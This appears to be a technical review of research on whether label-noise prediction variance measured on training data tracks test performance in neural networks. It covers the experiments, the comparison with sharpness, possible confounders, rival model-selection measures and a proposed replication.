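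Label noise violates the assumption about C, because it moves the weights farthest in directions that affect the training outputs only weakly, and not at all in directions that do not affect them. In the linear model with 500 whitened inputs and 100 examples, the Jacobian never changes, so the theorem holds for equal displacement in all weights. But the variance from label noise is about four times as large on the training inputs as on test inputs.

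The assumption holds better for stationary fluctuation. In noisy linear regression with small steps and independent batches, C is close to a multiple of the identity. This fails if batches are shuffled or if the noise grows faster than the curvature.

The theorem also requires training and test inputs from the same distribution, which nobody can verify for future data. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) studies how solutions of optimisation problems change with the data, without assuming a common distribution. Its bounds relate performance on the old and new data through an error term that measures how close the two datasets are. In the two-weight regression, such a term would have to grow when v starts to range over ±2.

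### Tests of the agreement

Arpit tested whether the variances on training and test data agree far outside the theorem's conditions. The first experiment had 324 synthetic configurations, 108 with label noise and 216 with SGD noise. They varied in target function (three kinds), number of inputs (10 to 50), depth (two to four layers) and width (1 and 256). Each used 1,000 training examples, 5,000 test examples, and up to 20 refits or about 40 snapshots. The variances spanned more than five orders of magnitude, and the training and test values were close even at width 1. The agreement was just as good for models with a large gap between training and test loss.

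The result at width 1 is not very surprising, because the network has fewer than 60 weights and 1,000 examples are plenty to estimate how its outputs respond to each weight. In linear regression with 50 whitened inputs and 1,000 examples, the variance of the predictions from label noise is 0.050σ² on training inputs and 0.053σ² on test inputs. With 10 examples, the variances are σ² and 0.26σ². Arpit's second experiment fixed the width at 256 and varied the number of examples, and the agreement did fail at 10 examples.

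Wide networks have enough weights to fit 1,000 noisy labels, so the agreement needs another explanation in their case. It may arise because the refitting was brief. The weights then move mostly in directions that change the network's outputs on many examples, and these directions should affect its outputs on new inputs about as much. With stronger noise (standard deviation 0.1), wide networks did fit the noise on the training inputs, and the agreement failed, as it does in an interpolating linear model.

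Doubling a displacement quadruples both values, so much of the wide range of variances reflects the size of the disturbance and does not make the agreement more convincing. The ratio between the two values is a better summary, and Arpit compares it with a band of 50 per cent around equality.

Results on images were similar. The two variances stayed close for MobileNetV2 networks of four widths, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10. For ResNets of four depths, they disagreed when the refit used a single training image, mostly agreed to within the band with 10 images, and agreed closely with 10,000. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

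A measure of robustness to weight noise taken on training data can rank models in the wrong order for test performance. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, while adding random noise of various strengths to the weights. They then measured how each network performed under weight noise. The network trained with the strongest noise had the best test performance but the worst training performance at every noise level tried. This is consistent with Arpit, because networks whose outputs move by similar amounts can still have different losses if their predictions were not equally good before the noise was added.

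### Lower variance and lower test loss

Arpit compared variance with test performance in several ways. All of the comparisons in the table use label noise.

| What varied | Models | Training examples | Refits per model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width, synthetic regression | 6 widths, from 128 to 1,600 | 1,000 | 50 | Variance and test loss fell together |
| Width, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 4 MobileNetV2 networks per dataset | 4,000 | 20 | Variance and test loss fell together |
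| One regulariser at a time, CIFAR-10 | 5 sizes of multilayer perceptron, 5 or 6 strengths | 10,000 | 20 | U-shaped for dropout and label smoothing |
| Three regularisers together, CIFAR-10 | 4 widths of ResNet-18, 5 recipes | 10,000 | 20 | The same recipe had the lowest variance and test loss at every width |
| Architecture, ImageNet | 7 pretrained networks | 10,000 | 5 | Lower variance generally went with higher accuracy |
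| Regularisation, Oxford Pets | 4 pretrained networks, 5 recipes | 3,680 | 5 | Lower variance went with higher accuracy within each network |

In the synthetic width sweep, Arpit could also compute the variance from the full Jacobian. The refits matched this value closely in wide networks but less well in narrow ones.

The U-shape appeared when regularisation became strong. Moderate dropout or label smoothing lowered both the variance and the test loss. More of either kept lowering the variance, but the network began to underfit and its test loss rose. All the weight-decay settings left the training loss low, so only the part of the curve where variance and test loss fall together appeared. Arpit therefore recommends the measure only for models with a low training loss.

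A similar turning point appeared within single training runs. Arpit trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with 30 per cent of the labels wrong throughout, and estimated the variance every five epochs from 10,000 training images and five refits. The variance rose until about epoch 125, when the network had nearly fitted its noisy labels, and then fell while validation accuracy rose. The learning rate also fell towards zero over the run, which could have caused both the drop in variance and the rise in accuracy.

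Two runs with BERT-small, a language model with 29 million weights, make the late drop in variance look less informative. Arpit fine-tuned the model on news and question classification with 20 per cent wrong labels. The variance peaked after about 22 and 30 of the 50 epochs and then fell, but validation accuracy had already levelled off. The peak marked when the models had memorised their training labels, rather than the best time to stop training.

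The Oxford Pets experiment, which used photographs of 37 breeds with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, is the closest to realistic use. Within each of the four pretrained networks, recipes with lower variance gave higher accuracy on 3,669 correctly labelled images. Variance was a less reliable guide to accuracy across networks, since networks with similar variance differed in accuracy.

The correlation also depended on the optimiser. It was poor in preliminary runs with SGD, where the networks memorised fewer of the wrong labels and ended with a higher training loss. Arpit used AdamW instead, which lowered the training loss. SGD often generalises better on image data with wrong labels, so the measure may fail on the models that a practitioner would prefer.

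### Sharpness as a predictor of label-noise sensitivity

To compare label-noise variance directly with sharpness, Arpit trained a four-layer network of width 256 on 3,000 synthetic examples with seven strengths of weight decay. For each trained network, Arpit estimated the sharpness as the trace of G_train and the label-noise variance from 50 refits. The rank correlation between training-set and test-set variance was near 1. Sharpness had a strong negative correlation with test-set variance, and the flattest network was the most sensitive to label noise.

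The outcome in this comparison is sensitivity to label noise, not test loss. Arpit measured this sensitivity with the same refits on both datasets, which favours the refitting measure. Still, the result shows that a flat minimum can respond strongly to wrong labels.

Arpit explains the reversal by the singular values sᵢ of the Jacobian. Sharpness is proportional to the sum of sᵢ², which the largest values dominate, while the label-noise formula adds up Bᵢᵢ/sᵢ², where small values can dominate. This may account for the variance on test inputs. On the training inputs, however, Bᵢᵢ is exactly sᵢ²/n, so the singular values cancel and leave

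training-set variance = (σ²/n) Σ φᵢ²,

where φᵢ is the fraction of noise pattern i that the refit reproduces. Small singular values lower φᵢ when the refit is brief or has a penalty, so they cannot raise this variance.

The number of noise patterns a network can fit could explain the results on both datasets. Suppose one network has one squared singular value of 100 and nine of 0.01, and another has ten of 1. The first is ten times as sharp. With a penalty of γ = 0.1 on the displacement, φᵢ is sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + 0.1), and the sum of φᵢ² is 1.07 for the first network and 8.3 for the second. The flatter network is more sensitive because it responds to label errors in ten directions instead of one. It would be easy to check from the Jacobian spectra of Arpit's networks whether weight decay had this effect.

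### Why variance might track test loss

The decomposition of test error does not explain these correlations. It adds prediction variance to the squared error at w\*, and the clean test loss in Arpit's experiments approximates the squared error. The formula does not require the two terms to rise or fall together, and Arpit acknowledges that their relation is an empirical question. The experimenter also chooses the size of the added noise, and doubling it roughly quadruples the variance under SGD refitting but leaves the test loss at w\* unchanged, so the measure can at best rank models.

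A more promising explanation goes through the generalisation gap. Consider a linear method whose predictions at the training inputs are Ay, where y holds the noisy labels and A is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues φᵢ. If fresh noisy labels for the same inputs serve as test data, the expected squared error exceeds the training error by

(2σ²/n) Σ φᵢ.

With 20 weights and 100 examples, 20 of the φᵢ are 1 and the rest are 0, so the gap is 0.4σ² and the training-set variance is 0.2σ². Both grow with the number of noise patterns that the method can fit. For nonlinear models, *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance* (Okuno and Yano, 2021) shows that a related quantity, the functional variance, characterises the gap in some overparameterised settings. The functional variance measures how much the model's fit to the training data varies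 when the weights are drawn from a Bayesian posterior.

Test loss is training loss plus the gap, so if the variance tracks the gap, the U-shape follows. Among models with training loss near zero, the one with the smallest gap has the lowest test loss. Strong regularisation keeps shrinking the gap but raises training loss, and eventually training loss rises by more than the gap shrinks, so test loss rises.

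In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) document this problem for a different training-set measure, based on a network's average squared activations. They trained pools of 48 networks on tasks such as predicting the properties of molecules and proteins, and tested them on data from a different distribution. On the molecular tasks, after adjusting for architecture and learning rate, the measure's rank correlations with the gap were about 0.16 to 0.35. But it did not reliably select better models than validation data did, and adding it to validation worsened selection on one protein task.

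On another protein task, the network it typically selected had 99.8 per cent of its units permanently inactive and gave almost the same output for every input. Arpit's measure would also favour such networks, because if only the output bias can move, the network can fit only the average of the added noise, so the variance is small, at σ²/n. Requiring a low training loss rules them out.

The scale of the outputs is another possible confounder. Doubling the weights and bias of a classifier's last layer doubles its logits without changing any predicted class. Arpit's noise grows with the average logit, so a complete refit would then move the outputs twice as far and quadruple the variance. Cross-entropy on test data often rises too, because confident mistakes add more to the loss. Label smoothing and weight decay can shrink the logits, which could lower both the variance and the test loss without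 improving the predicted classes. Dividing the variance by the square of the noise level would remove much of this effect. The Pets comparison is less affected by scale because it measures accuracy, which depends only on the predicted classes.

The rescaling objection to sharpness also applies to this measure. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without changing the function at w\* still changes which displacement is shortest, and therefore changes the response at test inputs.

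### Rival measures and a better test

A global variance has a firmer link to test error in some settings. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, measures how much the predicted class at a new input varies between models trained on different samples. Suppose there are two classes, and let m be the difference between their true probabilities at that input. If a retrained model departs from its most common prediction with probability π, its error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by

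mπ if the most common prediction is right, and m(1 − π) if it is wrong.

For m = 0.8 and π = 0.1, the excess is 0.08 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. Lower variability helps when the common prediction is right and hurts when it is wrong. The local decomposition does not determine whether the common prediction is right, but Nikolaou argues that it usually is for flexible, overparameterised models.

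Nikolaou tested a model-selection method on 15 real datasets with label noise, using five seeds each. The method trains each candidate on two separate halves of the data and selects the one whose two versions agree most on unlabelled inputs. Among overparameterised candidates, the selected model's shortfall from the best candidate was 60 per cent smaller than with a held-out validation set and 44 per cent smaller than with two-fold cross-validation. The shortfall was about the same as with five-fold cross-validation, but the method used a quarter of the compute. The method fails when candidates underfit or when label errors favour one class. In regression, it works only if the candidates have similar bias, because interpolation does not keep bias small there.

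Nikolaou's method needs retraining and fresh inputs, whereas Arpit's needs only the trained model and its training inputs. But because Arpit's method refits near w\*, it cannot show whether a different training sample would have led to a different minimum.

Measuring only small displacements may also miss something that matters for the gap. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen pairs of measures, each combining sharpness with the size of the weights or of the function they represent. Suitable pairs explained the gap well across many settings. Sharpness measured over larger weight changes often did much better than the infinitesimal version, which sometimes failed. Arpit's theory is accurate only for displacements small enough for the linear approximation, but sensitivity may be most informative at larger ones.

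No independent replication of Arpit's results seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A useful one would fix the refitting procedure in advance, since Arpit's experiments used 3 to 500 epochs, two optimisers, and learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻³. It would train each recipe from several seeds, compare many networks with the same architecture and closely matched training losses, and report both the correlation and how good the selected model is. It would use validation loss, training loss and average logit size as baselines.

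The test should also include changes to training that barely affect performance. Zhang and Louis (2025) find in *Position* that switching between variants of SGD or adjusting the learning rate can greatly change, or even reverse, the trends in many measures of generalisation. The Pets networks trained with SGD would be a good place to start, because the correlation has already failed for them once.
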